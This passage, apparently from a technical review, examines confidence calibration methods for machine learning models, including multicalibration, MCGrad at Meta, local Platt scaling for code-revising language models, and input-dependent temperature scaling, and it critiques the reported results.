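The first three models were well calibrated overall without any correction, and multicalibration did not significantly improve their worst group. Some of the remaining gap of 0.08 is probably noise, since a group of 100 people would typically show a gap of about 0.03 by chance. The other three models started out badly calibrated, and multicalibration improved them a lot. For naive Bayes, isotonic regression achieved most of that improvement with one shared curve, but it did not help the support vector machine or the decision tree.

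The original algorithm finished with the same error and the same accuracy, 83.5%, for all six models, probably because the best setting gave all the training data to the calibrator and left none for the model. The neural network on its own was 86.4% accurate.

On three of the other tabular datasets, the gains for the well-calibrated models were between 0 and 0.01. On the mortgage data, however, the gains were 0.03 to 0.07 even for neural networks, random forests and logistic regression. The neural network's group error was lowest when 40% of the data was reserved for calibration, which lowered accuracy by about 2%. The paper's summary that multicalibration does not improve neural networks on tabular data is therefore slightly too strong.

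Multicalibration did better on images and text. The original algorithm lowered the worst group's error in five of six experiments, and isotonic regression lowered it in four. For a model applied to slides of lymph-node tissue, the original algorithm reduced this error from 0.07 to 0.02. For a small language model that detects toxic comments, isotonic regression reduced it from 0.060 to 0.032, while both multicalibration algorithms reduced it only to 0.043. For a model of product reviews, the original algorithm did better than isotonic regression, with an error of 0.047 compared with 0.078, but it also lowered accuracy from 86.7% to 84.8%.

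Hansen and colleagues recommend trying a global calibrator first, then checking the worst group's error. Their results are the best evidence against using local calibration routinely. A shared curve can correct every group if all of them are wrong in the same direction by similar amounts, and that seems to have been common here. But most of the tabular groups came from features such as age and race, and a model trained on those features can learn how outcomes differ between the groups. The results are weaker evidence about groups that depend on something the model handles poorly, such as the language of a question.

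Later studies mostly agree. In one test on census data, *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) found that isotonic regression lowered the multicalibration error from 0.047 to 0.032. Platt scaling raised it to 0.406, but it raised the error over the whole population almost as much, so the curve itself was a bad fit. In *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026), multicalibration left the worst group's ECE at 0.034 on celebrity photographs, while temperature scaling increased it to 0.048. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) notes that multicalibration has a limited effect on tabular data, so it includes tests on images and text. One difficulty, according to *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026), is that predictions must be rounded to a fixed set of values again at every step.

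### Groups for a language model's answers

A question typed into a chatbot doesn't come with columns for age or income, so the developer has to create the groups. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, clustered the questions by their embeddings and, separately, asked a language model which of a list of categories, such as mathematics or law, each question belonged to. The labels from the language model give groups that people can understand, but they require extra calls to the model for every new question.

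They also changed the algorithm to reduce overfitting. It now corrects all examples in a group whose confidence is above or below a threshold, rather than only those in a narrow interval, so each correction uses more data. It fits a slope and an intercept rather than a constant shift. It stops when the Brier score on separate validation data no longer improves or when the next set to correct is too small.

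The experiments used four language models, six sets of questions and p(True) as the raw confidence. The Brier scores below are averages over the four models, with groups formed by clustering. Linear scaling is a global calibrator with a slope and an intercept, like Platt scaling, but it is fitted by minimizing the Brier score.

| Questions | No calibrator | Linear scaling | Original algorithm | Modified algorithm |
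|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigBench | 0.324 | 0.246 | 0.259 | 0.242 |
| MMLU | 0.305 | 0.228 | 0.252 | 0.225 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.261 | 0.236 | 0.252 | 0.236 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.476 | 0.204 | 0.305 | 0.202 |
| MathQA | 0.377 | 0.173 | 0.190 | 0.173 |
| TriviaQA | 0.280 | 0.201 | 0.208 | 0.197 |

The original algorithm was worse than the global calibrator on all six sets. The modified algorithm beat the global calibrator on four sets and tied it on two. Its largest advantage was about 0.004, whereas the global calibrator alone had lowered the score by 0.025 to 0.27. A simpler method, logistic regression with one added term per group, did about as well as the modified algorithm, although it is designed only to get the average right in each group.

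Detommaso and colleagues also measured calibration error within 16 MMLU subjects, using groups labelled by a language model. Their measure is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. Its mean over the subjects was 0.091 before calibration, 0.027 after linear scaling and 0.023 after the modified algorithm. The modified algorithm had lower error than linear scaling in every subject, and the difference was larger than average for security questions, at 0.024 against 0.038 for linear scaling. Using groups therefore seems to help, but most of the original error was overconfidence shared across subjects.

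*Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) is a more recent attempt to apply multicalibration to language models.

### Multicalibration at Meta

The strongest evidence for multicalibration comes from Meta, which applies it to hundreds of models that make over a million predictions per second. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. The developer supplies features, such as age and country, instead of groups. MCGrad then fits a series of small decision trees that predict the remaining error from the features and the current prediction. Each tree divides the data into regions, such as "under 30, in Brazil, with a prediction above 0.6", and gives each region its own correction. Because the corrections change the predictions, MCGrad repeats the fit until NLL on held-out data stops improving. If the first round doesn't help,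 it keeps the original model.

On 11 public datasets, MCGrad lowered the multicalibration error of a logistic regression model by 56% on average, compared with 10% for isotonic regression and 1% for the original algorithm. These errors were measured over a very large collection of automatically generated groups. On the groups that Hansen and colleagues had defined, MCGrad lowered the error by 54%, isotonic regression by 16% and the original algorithm by 36%. Tax and colleagues conclude that isotonic regression is not a good substitute for multicalibration and that multicalibration need not make predictions worse.

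The two studies disagree less than this suggests. The error measure in *MCGrad* divides each group's gap by the gap that chance would typically produce, so the same gap counts for more in a larger dataset. MCGrad reduced this error by 93% on census data for 3.2 million people, but by only 3% on the medical data and 4% on the credit default data. Hansen and colleagues also found little to gain on those two datasets. Some of the improvement also came from making a simple model, logistic regression, better at telling cases apart, because decision trees can learn patterns that it misses.

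Meta's live tests avoid the second problem because they started with models that were already large collections of decision trees with Platt scaling. Replacing Platt scaling with MCGrad significantly improved 24 of 27 models. For the four with detailed records, a score for ranking positive cases above negative ones rose by 1.4% to 33.4%. Platt scaling with a positive slope can't change the ranking, so these gains came from MCGrad's use of the features.

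On a second platform, MCGrad lowered ECE for 86% of 120 models, with a median reduction of 54%. The baseline was models without the extra calibration step, so a global calibrator might have achieved much of this reduction. In the worst tenth of cases, ECE rose by at least 7.6%. Tax and colleagues examined some of these cases and mostly found mistakes in how engineers had set up the data, such as training and test sets from different populations. They have not tested MCGrad on text or images.

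### Choosing the groups

Multicalibration guarantees nothing about groups not on the list, as the short geography questions show. Tax and colleagues found that many engineers at Meta struggled to say which groups mattered.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues suggest making the list of groups very large by including every group that a simple rule can pick out, such as any combination of four attributes. The number of labels needed grows slowly with the number of groups, but checking every group can take too long. A learning algorithm can search for a miscalibrated group instead, although for some families of rules this search is also computationally hard.

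The list also cannot include every possible group. Hansen and colleagues point out that the inputs a model gets wrong also form a group, and the model is miscalibrated on that group by definition. Calibration on it would require a perfect model.

A developer who supplies features, as in MCGrad, doesn't have to define groups but must still decide which information might matter. If group membership is missing from the data, a second model can estimate it. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025) proves that multicalibrating on these estimates lowers an upper limit on the error in the true groups, and tests this on census data and medical images.

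For text and images, the miscalibrated regions may not match any category a developer would think of, an objection Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) raise in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*. They learn the regions from the model's errors, while other researchers use a clustering algorithm to form the groups.

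## A separate curve for each cluster: language models that revise code

A clustering algorithm can form the groups for a calibrator when nobody can name them in advance. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, tried this on language models that edit existing code. Their method, local Platt scaling, clusters the revisions by their embeddings and fits a separate Platt curve to each cluster. Compared with one global Platt curve, local scaling lowered calibration error slightly on two tasks and by a lot on a third. They take the large improvement as a sign of heterogeneity. On that task, however, the calibration and test data came from different sources, and this mismatch seems from the numbers to have been the global curve's main problem.

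The study started from a failure reported in *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (Spiess, Gros and colleagues, 2024), which fitted global Platt curves to several kinds of confidence in computer-written code. Average ECE fell from 0.32 to 0.03, but scaling did not make any kind of confidence more useful for program repair, in which a model fixes a bug. Like the model that always states 0.61, a nearly flat curve can have an ECE close to zero without helping anyone choose between fixes. To detect this, Spiess and colleagues compare the Brier score with p(1 − p), the Brier score of a model that always states its accuracy p. The skill score is the fraction by which the real confidences lower that score.

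### Three tasks and 14 models

In bug repair and vulnerability repair, the model receives a piece of JavaScript or TypeScript code and the rule that a tool flagged it for breaking. The tool scans code without running it. The vulnerability rules concern security, and the bug rules concern ordinary faults such as duplicate variable names. In code review, the model receives code in one of nine programming languages and a human reviewer's comment, and must make the change the reviewer asked for.

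Lin and colleagues judge the revisions in up to three ways. Exact match requires the same text as the human's version, apart from spaces and line breaks. Edit progress is (d₀ − d₁)/d₀, where d₀ is the number of edits between the original code and the human's version, and d₁ is the number between the model's revision and the human's version. If d₀ is 20 and d₁ is 5, progress is 0.75. A revision counts as right if its progress is positive, so one with d₁ = 19 also passes. For vulnerabilities, they also rerun the scanner and count a revision as right if the original warning disappears and no new one appears.

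They tested 14 open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. Accuracy varied widely:

| Task | Calibration examples | Test examples | Exact match | Edit progress | Checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug repair | 1,917 | 777 | 14–41% | 35–67% | – |
| Vulnerability repair | 1,615 | 1,041 | 4–12% | 16–31% | 40–73% |
| Code review | 1,917 | 900 | 17–52% | 35–72% | – |

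Exact matches were so rare in vulnerability repair that Lin and colleagues did not fit calibrators for them.

For the two repair tasks, the calibration and test examples come from the same benchmark but from different code repositories. For code review, the test examples come from a small, hand-curated set. Lin and colleagues had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rename variables, reorder statements and rephrase the comments in this set, so that the tested models could not rely on having seen the examples in training. The calibration examples come from a separate, much noisier collection of 150,000 reviews. Gemini filtered out the bad ones, and it judged 88% correctly in a check of 50 examples.

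### The least certain token

Most of a revision repeats the original code, and a language model copies code with near certainty. Averaging the probabilities of all tokens therefore hides the few places where the model had to choose an edit. Suppose a revision has 100 tokens, 99 with a probability of 0.99 and one with 0.30. That one token lowers the average only from 0.99 to 0.98, but it lowers the minimum token probability from 0.99 to 0.30. The minimum suits code because a single wrong token can break a program.

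Lin and colleagues also tried two averages over only the least certain tokens, one of which gives more weight to tokens that later output depends on. The plain minimum did best overall.

Bin coverage shows whether a calibrator gives every answer about the same confidence. It is the number of bins, out of ten of equal width, that contain at least one calibrated confidence. In bug repair, with exact match as the standard, a global Platt curve on the average token probability put all revisions into a single bin for five of the 14 models. With the minimum token probability, the global curve covered five to nine bins.

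ECE alone would be misleading for CodeLlama-70B. The model got 40.5% of the bug repairs exactly right, so always stating a confidence of 0.405 would give a Brier score of 0.24. A global curve fitted to the geometric mean of the token probabilities had an ECE of 0.03, but its outputs fell into only two bins and its Brier score was also 0.24. A global curve fitted to the minimum token probability had an ECE of 0.04, but its outputs fell into eight bins and its Brier score was 0.20, a skill score of about 0.17.

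Bin coverage is a crude measure. A bin counts as covered if it contains a single answer, and random confidences would cover all ten. A model that assigned 1 to every correct answer and 0 to every wrong one would cover only two. Higher coverage is an improvement only if the Brier score improves as well.

Part of the minimum's advantage may also come from how Lin and colleagues fitted the curves. On code review, the averages ranked right revisions above wrong ones slightly better than the minimum did, but their values for right and wrong revisions typically differed by only 0.01 to 0.03. Spreading such close values over the whole range requires a very steep curve, which the standard fitting method penalizes. Stretching the averages before fitting might have made them more competitive.

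### How local Platt scaling works

Fitting the calibrator takes six steps:

1. Run the language model on every calibration example. Record its revision, the minimum token probability s and whether the revision was right.
2. Turn the input and the revision into an embedding with a separate model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B.
3. Shrink the embedding to 20 numbers with UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points close together. The choice of 20 follows earlier work, including that of Detommaso and colleagues.
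4. Append s, which makes 21 numbers per example.
5. Cluster the examples with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense patches of points. It decides the number of clusters itself and labels isolated points as outliers.
6. Fit a Platt curve σ(wₖs + bₖ) to the examples in each cluster k.

For a new revision, the calibrator finds the nearest calibration example and applies the curve of that example's cluster. Two revisions with the same raw score s of 0.4 could then get calibrated scores of 0.8 and 0.3 if they are in different clusters. If the nearest example is an outlier, the calibrator uses either the global curve or the uncorrected score s.

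The developer has to choose a minimum cluster size, a setting for how dense a cluster must be, and a fallback. Lin and colleagues tried five minimum sizes, six density settings and two fallbacks, which makes 60 combinations. The best combinations produced between three and 13 clusters for the repair tasks and between three and seven for code review.

Since s is one of the 21 numbers, clusters can differ in score as well as in content. *Conditional Performance Guarantee for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) clusters on an uncertainty score alone. A calibrator built on such clusters would still be global, because it would use only the score.

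### Small gains on repairs, large gains on code review

In bug repair, the global curve on the minimum token probability had an ECE of 0.08 or less for every model. Local curves lowered it for 12 of the 14 models under each standard of correctness, but by at most 0.05. Most of the resulting ECEs for exact match were 0.02 to 0.04. With 777 test examples spread over about eight bins, perfectly calibrated confidences would have an ECE of about 0.03 by chance, so there was little room for improvement. The Brier score fell by at most 0.02.

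Lin and colleagues simulated a tool that hides any revision whose confidence is below a threshold. For CodeLlama-70B, with revisions judged by exact match, thresholds were usable up to 0.44 with the whole-output averages and a global curve, and up to 0.73 with the new scores and local curves. Most of that difference probably comes from the new scores rather than the local curves, because the global curve on the minimum token probability already covered as many bins as the local ones.

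Local curves gave mixed results on vulnerability repair. For edit progress, ECE fell for only five models, by 0.01 each, and no Brier score changed at two decimal places. For checks passed, the global curve on the minimum had put all revisions into one bin for two models. Local curves spread each model's revisions over more than one bin, with six for CodeLlama-70B.

On code review, the global curves failed badly and the local ones helped most models a great deal. These are some of the results for the minimum token probability:

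| Model and standard | ECE, global | ECE, local | Brier, global | Brier, local | Bins, global | Bins, local |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B, edit progress | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 5 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-LLM-67B, edit progress | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 5 | 8 |
| CodeLlama-70B, edit progress | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 5 | 7 |
| CodeLlama-70B, exact match | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 7 | 8 |
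| Llama-3.1-70B, exact match | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 7 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, exact match | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 3 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B, exact match | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 2 | 6 |

ECE fell for 11 of the 14 models with exact match and for 12 with edit progress. It did not change for DeepSeek-V2-Lite and its coding variant under either standard. For DeepSeek-LLM-7B, local curves made ECE and the Brier score worse with exact match. Lin and colleagues chose the settings by ECE, Brier score and bin coverage together, so covering four more bins probably outweighed the worse ECE and Brier score.

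For CodeLlama-70B, the local curves had a Brier score of 0.22, which is better than the global curve's 0.25 but worse than a constant prediction would achieve. The model made progress on 72.4% of the reviews, so always stating a probability of 0.724 would give a score of 0.20.

### Why the Brier scores improved less

ECE averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy, while the Brier score includes the average of their squares. If every confidence is off by 0.25, ECE is 0.25, but miscalibration adds only 0.25² = 0.0625 to the Brier score. Shrinking the gap to 0.10 lowers ECE by 0.15 and the Brier score by 0.0625 − 0.01, or about 0.05. This happened with CodeLlama-7B, whose Brier score for edit progress fell from 0.27 to 0.22.

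The same calculation for all 14 models gives the fall in the Brier score to expect from better calibration alone, if each model's gap were the same for every answer:

| Standard (code review) | Mean ECE, global to local | Expected fall in Brier score | Actual fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.154 to 0.115 | 0.011 | 0.002 |
| Edit progress | 0.185 to 0.104 | 0.024 | 0.019 |

When regions have different accuracies at the same score, correcting them also makes a calibrator better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, as in the geography and law example. So if differences between clusters had been the main problem in code review, the Brier scores should have fallen by more than the calibration gains explain. On average, they fell by less. The remaining gaps may have been uneven, which would make their squares larger than assumed in this calculation, or the local calibrator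 may have become slightly worse at ranking the revisions.

The clearest sign of real heterogeneity is in vulnerability repair, with checks passed as the standard. For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the Brier score fell from 0.22 to 0.20, and the drop in ECE from 0.05 to 0.03 explains less than 0.002 of that. The Brier score fell for seven of the twelve models that had a usable global curve for comparison, usually by 0.01. This pattern makes sense if some security rules are easier to satisfy than others and the clusters partly match the rules. The gains are small, though, and probably overstated because of how Lin and colleagues chose their settings.

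### Different clusters or different data?

Lin and colleagues infer that errors vary more from case to case in code review than in the repair tasks, because a single curve works on the repair tasks but fails on code review. They point out that a reviewer can ask for almost anything, while each scanner rule describes one narrow fault. But code review was also the only task for which they fitted the curves on one dataset and tested them on another. Even if every cluster behaves the same way, a curve moved to a new dataset can be too low everywhere, as happened when Ma and colleagues applied a curve fitted on GSMHard to GSM8K.

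With whole-output averages, the global curves for CodeLlama-70B were nearly flat, and their ECE on the code-review test was about 0.31 for both exact match and edit progress. The model was right on 51.8% and 72.4% of the test cases by those measures, respectively, so its average confidences must have been roughly 0.21 and 0.41. A nearly flat Platt curve gives confidences close to the accuracy on its calibration set, so CodeLlama-70B was right about 30 percentage points less often on the calibration reviews than on the test reviews. Errors in Gemini's filtering could explain some of this gap, but probably not all of it. The hand-picked test comments may also be easier to follow.

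Lin and colleagues also replaced Platt scaling with other calibrators, for two models per task. The ECEs for exact match on code review were:

| Calibrator | CodeLlama-70B, global | CodeLlama-70B, local | Qwen2.5-72B, global | Qwen2.5-72B, local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Histogram binning | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
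| Temperature scaling | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.16 |

Isotonic regression and histogram binning can fit curves of almost any shape, but as global calibrators they did at most 0.01 better than Platt scaling, so the shape of the curve was not the main problem. But a single global temperature did slightly better than local Platt scaling for both models. Temperature scaling has no intercept, so it can't lower all confidences to match a calibration set on which the model did badly. On bug repair, where the two datasets match, leaving out the intercept raised CodeLlama-70B's ECE from 0.04 to 0.18. On code review, leaving it out lowered ECE from 0.21 to 0.09, as one would expect if the intercept had been fitted to the wrong accuracy.

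Temperature scaling is still not a good choice for code review. It covered only two to five bins in these tests. For edit progress, global temperature scaling had ECEs of 0.21 and 0.14, compared with 0.18 and 0.08 for local Platt scaling.

Local Platt scaling can reduce the effect of a mismatch even without heterogeneity, because outliers can skip the correction. On code review, 24 of the 28 combinations of model and standard did best with the raw score as the fallback. Local curves changed nothing in four combinations, which may be the other four. If so, every improvement on code review came from a calibrator that left some revisions uncorrected. The result tables don't include the raw minimum token probability as a baseline, so they don't show how much of the gain came from not using the global curve.

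A plot of the embeddings shows that the calibration and test reviews lie in partly different places. Lin and colleagues treat this mismatch as another reason to use local curves with a fallback, but they don't separate its effect from that of heterogeneity.

The main results also very likely use settings chosen on the test set. The paper reports results for the "most optimal settings according to the three calibration metrics" and describes no separate validation data for choosing them. A follow-up experiment measures how many test examples the search needs to find the best settings, using up to 100% of the test set. Picking the best of 60 combinations this way would produce some improvement by luck, perhaps enough to explain many of the 0.01 and 0.02 gains on the repair tasks, but luck alone is unlikely to explain a fall from 0.25 to 0.10. However, the choice of fallback also uses test labels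 to decide whether the global curve can be trusted, an advantage the global curve does not have.

The paper's section on threats to validity covers leaked training data, small test sets, the choice of models and imperfect measures of correctness. It does not mention the choice of settings or the change of dataset.

In the follow-up experiment, 20% to 40% of the test set, or 180 to 360 labelled reviews from the new source, was enough to find good settings. A developer with that many labels could use them to refit the global curve, which has only two numbers to estimate. Fitting both kinds of calibrator on one part of the test set and comparing them on the rest would show how much heterogeneity remains when the fitting and test data come from the same source. Spiess and colleagues fitted their global curves in a similar way, on four-fifths of each dataset at a time.

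For bug and vulnerability repair, Lin and colleagues recommend calibrating the minimum token probability with a global curve unless a difference of 0.02 in ECE matters, because local curves require running an 8-billion-parameter embedding model on every revision. The results support that advice. Lin and colleagues also say that code review requires local curves, but that conclusion would be premature until someone has tried a global curve fitted on matching reviews.

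### Learning the groups instead of clustering

HDBSCAN groups revisions that look alike, whether or not the language model makes similar errors on them. Semantic-Aware Grouping, an earlier method for image classifiers, instead learns groups that improve calibration. To motivate the method, Yang, Zhan and Gan (2023), in *Beyond Probability Partitions*, turned CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, into a two-class problem with five of the original classes on each side. They fitted isotonic regression on the test labels, so the classifier was almost perfectly calibrated overall. It was still clearly underconfident on six of the original classes taken together and overconfident on the other four.

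Their method starts from the features that the classifier computes just before its logits. A small added layer turns these features into a probability of belonging to each of two groups, and each group has its own temperature. Yang and colleagues fit the layer and the two temperatures together to minimize NLL on validation data. They then freeze the layer, assign each image to one group and refit the temperatures on separate held-out data. They repeat the process from 20 random starting points, which divides the images in 20 different ways, and average the corrected predictions. As with a single temperature, accuracy stays the same.

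Dividing the images into more than two groups made the results worse because each group had fewer examples, but adding more two-way divisions improved the results. An image's final confidence depends on which group it falls into in each of the 20 divisions, so the correction can vary a lot between images even though each temperature is fitted on a large group.

In one division, a group was mainly airplanes, cars, birds, frogs, ships and trucks, and in another division, a group was mostly cats, deer and dogs. The method formed the groups without being given any information about these similarities.

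Yang and colleagues tested nine pairs of dataset and classifier. They drew the calibration data at random from the standard test set, so it matched the rest of that set. Grouping lowered ECE by 5% on average compared with a single temperature. The largest gain was on CIFAR-100 with an older network, VGG19, where ECE fell from 0.0485 to 0.0414. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it fell from 0.0182 to 0.0174. The average reduction was 9% when grouping started from a more flexible global calibrator, which blends temperature-scaled, original and uniform probabilities. Brier scores fell by only 0.7% for VGG19 and less than 0.1% for the ResNet-50.

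The extra validation data does not explain the whole gain. When a single temperature could also use that data, it beat the grouped temperatures on two of the nine pairs and lost on the other seven.

On all nine pairs, learning the groups and the temperatures on the same data gave a higher ECE than using a single temperature. For the ResNet-50, it nearly doubled the error, from 0.0182 to 0.0358. The layer had found groups that suited the errors in one sample. *Conditional Performance Guarantee for Large Reasoning Models* deals with a related problem by forming clusters on one part of the calibration set and fitting on the other, or by widening its error bound to allow for using the same examples twice. Local Platt scaling uses the same examples for both steps, but HDBSCAN forms the clusters without using information about which revisions were right, so they cannot fit chance errors in the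 same way.

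## A temperature predicted for each input: image models and chat models

Semantic-Aware Grouping gives every image in a group the same temperature. A calibrator can instead compute a temperature for each input x with a function T(x), usually a small neural network, and replace softmax(z) with softmax(z/T(x)). Developers fit the function on a calibration set without changing the original model.

As with a single temperature, a positive T(x) never changes an input's top answer. But two inputs with different temperatures can swap places in confidence. Suppose a classifier gives these logits for two photographs:

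| Photograph | Logits | Confidence at T = 1 | T(x) | New confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 1, 0 | 0.84 | 2.5 | 0.57 |
| B | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 0.8 | 0.73 |

After calibration, someone with time to check only the less certain answer would check A instead of B. This helps if the classifier is actually more likely to be wrong about A than about B.

Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, show why a single temperature cannot calibrate every input. Fitting it by NLL makes the average NLL on the calibration set equal to the average expected under the model's own probabilities. Only the averages have to match, so opposite errors on different inputs can cancel. They also prove that temperature scaling is the only calibrator of the form softmax(Wz + b), with the same W and b for all inputs, that never changes the top answer. A more flexible calibrator that preserves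 accuracy must therefore be nonlinear, and one option is a temperature that depends on the input.

### One temperature per pixel

In image segmentation, a network gives every pixel a label, such as road or pedestrian. These networks are usually correct inside an object and often wrong near its edges, so the correction may need to vary within a single image. In *Local Temperature Scaling for Probability Calibration*, Ding, Han and colleagues (2020) trained a second network to predict a temperature for each pixel from the image and its logits, minimizing NLL on held-out images. For comparison, they fitted one temperature for all images and a network that predicts one temperature per image.

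The tests used photographs of everyday scenes, street scenes filmed from a car, and brain scans. Ding and colleagues computed ECE for each test image and averaged the results. They did this for all labelled objects, for the pixels within two pixels of a boundary, and for the worst of ten random patches:

| Images and area | No calibrator | One temperature | One per image | One per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
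| Everyday scenes, all objects | 0.124 | 0.125 | 0.119 | 0.100 |
| Everyday scenes, boundaries | 0.244 | 0.157 | 0.164 | 0.134 |
| Everyday scenes, worst patch | 0.331 | 0.294 | 0.289 | 0.243 |
| Street scenes, all objects | 0.078 | 0.035 | 0.036 | 0.034 |
| Street scenes, worst patch | 0.254 | 0.177 | 0.176 | 0.166 |
| Brain scans, all objects | 0.056 | 0.014 | 0.015 | 0.009 |
| Brain scans, worst patch | 0.102 | 0.057 | 0.058 | 0.037 |

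A single temperature did not help over all objects in the everyday scenes, which differ greatly from one another. In the street scenes, which look alike and have only 11 labels, a single temperature removed more than half of the error, and a separate temperature for each pixel added almost nothing except in the worst patches. In all three tests, a temperature per image did about as well as a single temperature for all images, which suggests that most of the variation these networks could learn to correct was within images.

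Ding and colleagues also applied pixel temperatures to a street-scene network trained with focal loss, which gives less weight to easy examples and tends to produce better-calibrated networks. The temperatures lowered ECE over all objects from 0.035 to 0.031 but raised it near boundaries from 0.087 to 0.111.

A fourth test measured whether better probabilities improve a later step. To label a new brain scan, the system aligns many labelled scans with it, and a network estimates at each point how far to trust each aligned label. The system then combines the labels, giving more weight to the trusted ones. A single temperature cut the ECE of the trust estimates from 0.073 to 0.051, and pixel temperatures cut it to 0.007. Yet the overlap between the final segmentation and the correct one rose only from 81.19% to 81.27%. Ding and colleagues calculated 93.71% as the upper limit for better calibration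 by assigning a probability of 1 to every correct estimate and a low probability to every wrong one. Reaching that limit would require knowing which estimates are correct, which calibration alone cannot show.

### Lowering confidence in right and wrong answers alike

Image classifiers are usually overconfident, so the fitted temperature is usually above 1, which lowers confidence in every answer. Joy, Pinto and colleagues (2022), in *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration*, objected that right answers lose confidence along with wrong ones. They proposed lowering confidence only where the classifier is likely to be wrong and raising it elsewhere.

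The objection has force only if the input holds clues about which answers are likely to be wrong. Without such clues, right and wrong answers should get the same confidence. As their first piece of evidence, Joy and colleagues plotted the gap between each image's confidence and the accuracy of its confidence bin, and the gaps varied widely. But all images in a bin share one accuracy, so a flexible global curve could remove nearly all of these gaps. The plot shows that one temperature is too rigid, but it does not show whether images with the same confidence need different corrections.

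Their calibrator uses the features that the classifier computes just before its logits. A variational autoencoder, a network that learns a compressed description of its data, arranges these features into one cluster per class. A second small network receives a score for how well the image fits each cluster and returns a temperature. In a plot of two classes, most misclassified images lay far from the cluster centres, so these scores carry some information about errors.

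Joy and colleagues fit both networks together on held-out images, using NLL to train the temperature. Reusing the classifier's training images would fail. The classifier gets nearly all of them right, and NLL on a right answer always falls as the temperature falls, so the function would learn to predict low temperatures for every input. A single temperature has the same weakness on a smaller scale, since its best value is zero if the calibration set contains no errors, as Mattei and Loureiro point out.

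The experiments used two kinds of network on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. These are the ECEs for networks trained in the usual way:

| Dataset and network | No calibrator | One temperature | Predicted temperatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 0.0215 | 0.0093 | 0.0076 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 0.0375 | 0.0141 | 0.0113 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 0.0576 | 0.0376 | 0.0295 |
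| Tiny-ImageNet, WideResNet | 0.0754 | 0.0628 | 0.0518 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.0892 | 0.0764 | 0.0451 |

Predicted temperatures did better in every row, but some gains are smaller than the variation between training runs. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the gain was 0.0028 and the standard deviation between runs was about 0.005. The improvement is large only in the last row. The features did little to keep the models calibrated when the data changed. On CIFAR-10 images corrupted with noise, blur or fog, predicted temperatures lowered ResNet-50's ECE from 0.127 to 0.109 and WideResNet's only from 0.122 to 0.120.

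Joy and colleagues also tested ranking, which is closer to the original objection. They discarded the least confident answers step by step and averaged the accuracy of the remaining ones. For ResNet-50 on Tiny-ImageNet, this score was 79.8 with the original confidences, 79.6 with one temperature and 81.3 with predicted temperatures. In all four pairings of dataset and network, a single temperature lowered the score slightly and predicted temperatures raised it above the original. Most of these differences are also small compared with the variation between runs, but they are consistent in direction, and a global curve that keeps the order of confidences could not have produced the improvement.

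The predicted temperatures follow a plausible pattern. Animals in CIFAR-10 generally got higher temperatures than vehicles, and Yang and colleagues' grouping had similarly put cats, deer and dogs together. Joy and colleagues also blended the average features of two classes. The temperature rose sharply between a car and a bird but was high all the way between a cat and a dog, perhaps because something between a cat and a dog still looks like a possible animal.

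### Temperatures computed from the logits alone

A temperature function that uses only the logits must give two inputs with equal logits the same temperature, however different the inputs look. It is therefore a global calibrator, even though the temperature varies from input to input. It would not help in the geography and law example if both subjects produced the same logits. Joy and colleagues' function could give such inputs different temperatures because it uses features, and Ding and colleagues' could because it uses the image.

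However, the logits hold more information than the confidence. Suppose a classifier gives one image the probabilities 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, and another image 0.50 for the top class and 0.10 for each of five others. Both answers have a confidence of 0.50, but the margin, the gap between the two largest logits, is 0.11 for the first and 1.61 for the second. If answers with a narrow margin are right less often at the same confidence, a function of the logits can correct for that.

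*Parameterized Temperature Scaling for Boosting the Expressive Power in Post-Hoc Uncertainty Calibration* (Tomani, Cremers and Buettner, 2021) sorts the logits from largest to smallest, feeds the top ten to a network with two layers of five units, and fits the network by minimizing the squared error over all class probabilities. Sorting removes the information about which class each logit belongs to, so the network predicts the same temperature for an image split between cat and dog as for one split between ship and truck if their top ten logits have the same values.

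For the VGG19 network on CIFAR-100, the method reduced ECE from 0.130 to 0.008, while a single temperature reduced it to 0.036. On ImageNet, a fixed blend of temperature-scaled, original and uniform probabilities, with the same weights for every image, achieved most of the method's gain over a single temperature. For a ResNet-50, ECE was 0.0185 with a single temperature, 0.0134 with the new method and 0.0135 with the blend. The blend also came within 0.0005 of the new method for two of the other four ImageNet networks, but it was clearly worse for MobileNetV2, a small network, at 0.029 compared with 0.014.

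SMART goes further and computes the temperature from the margin m alone. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling*, justify this choice by asking how much the margin reveals about the temperature needed to reach a chosen confidence p. Write S = 1/p − 1 and let K be the number of classes. Dividing the other classes' total probability by the top class's gives S, so

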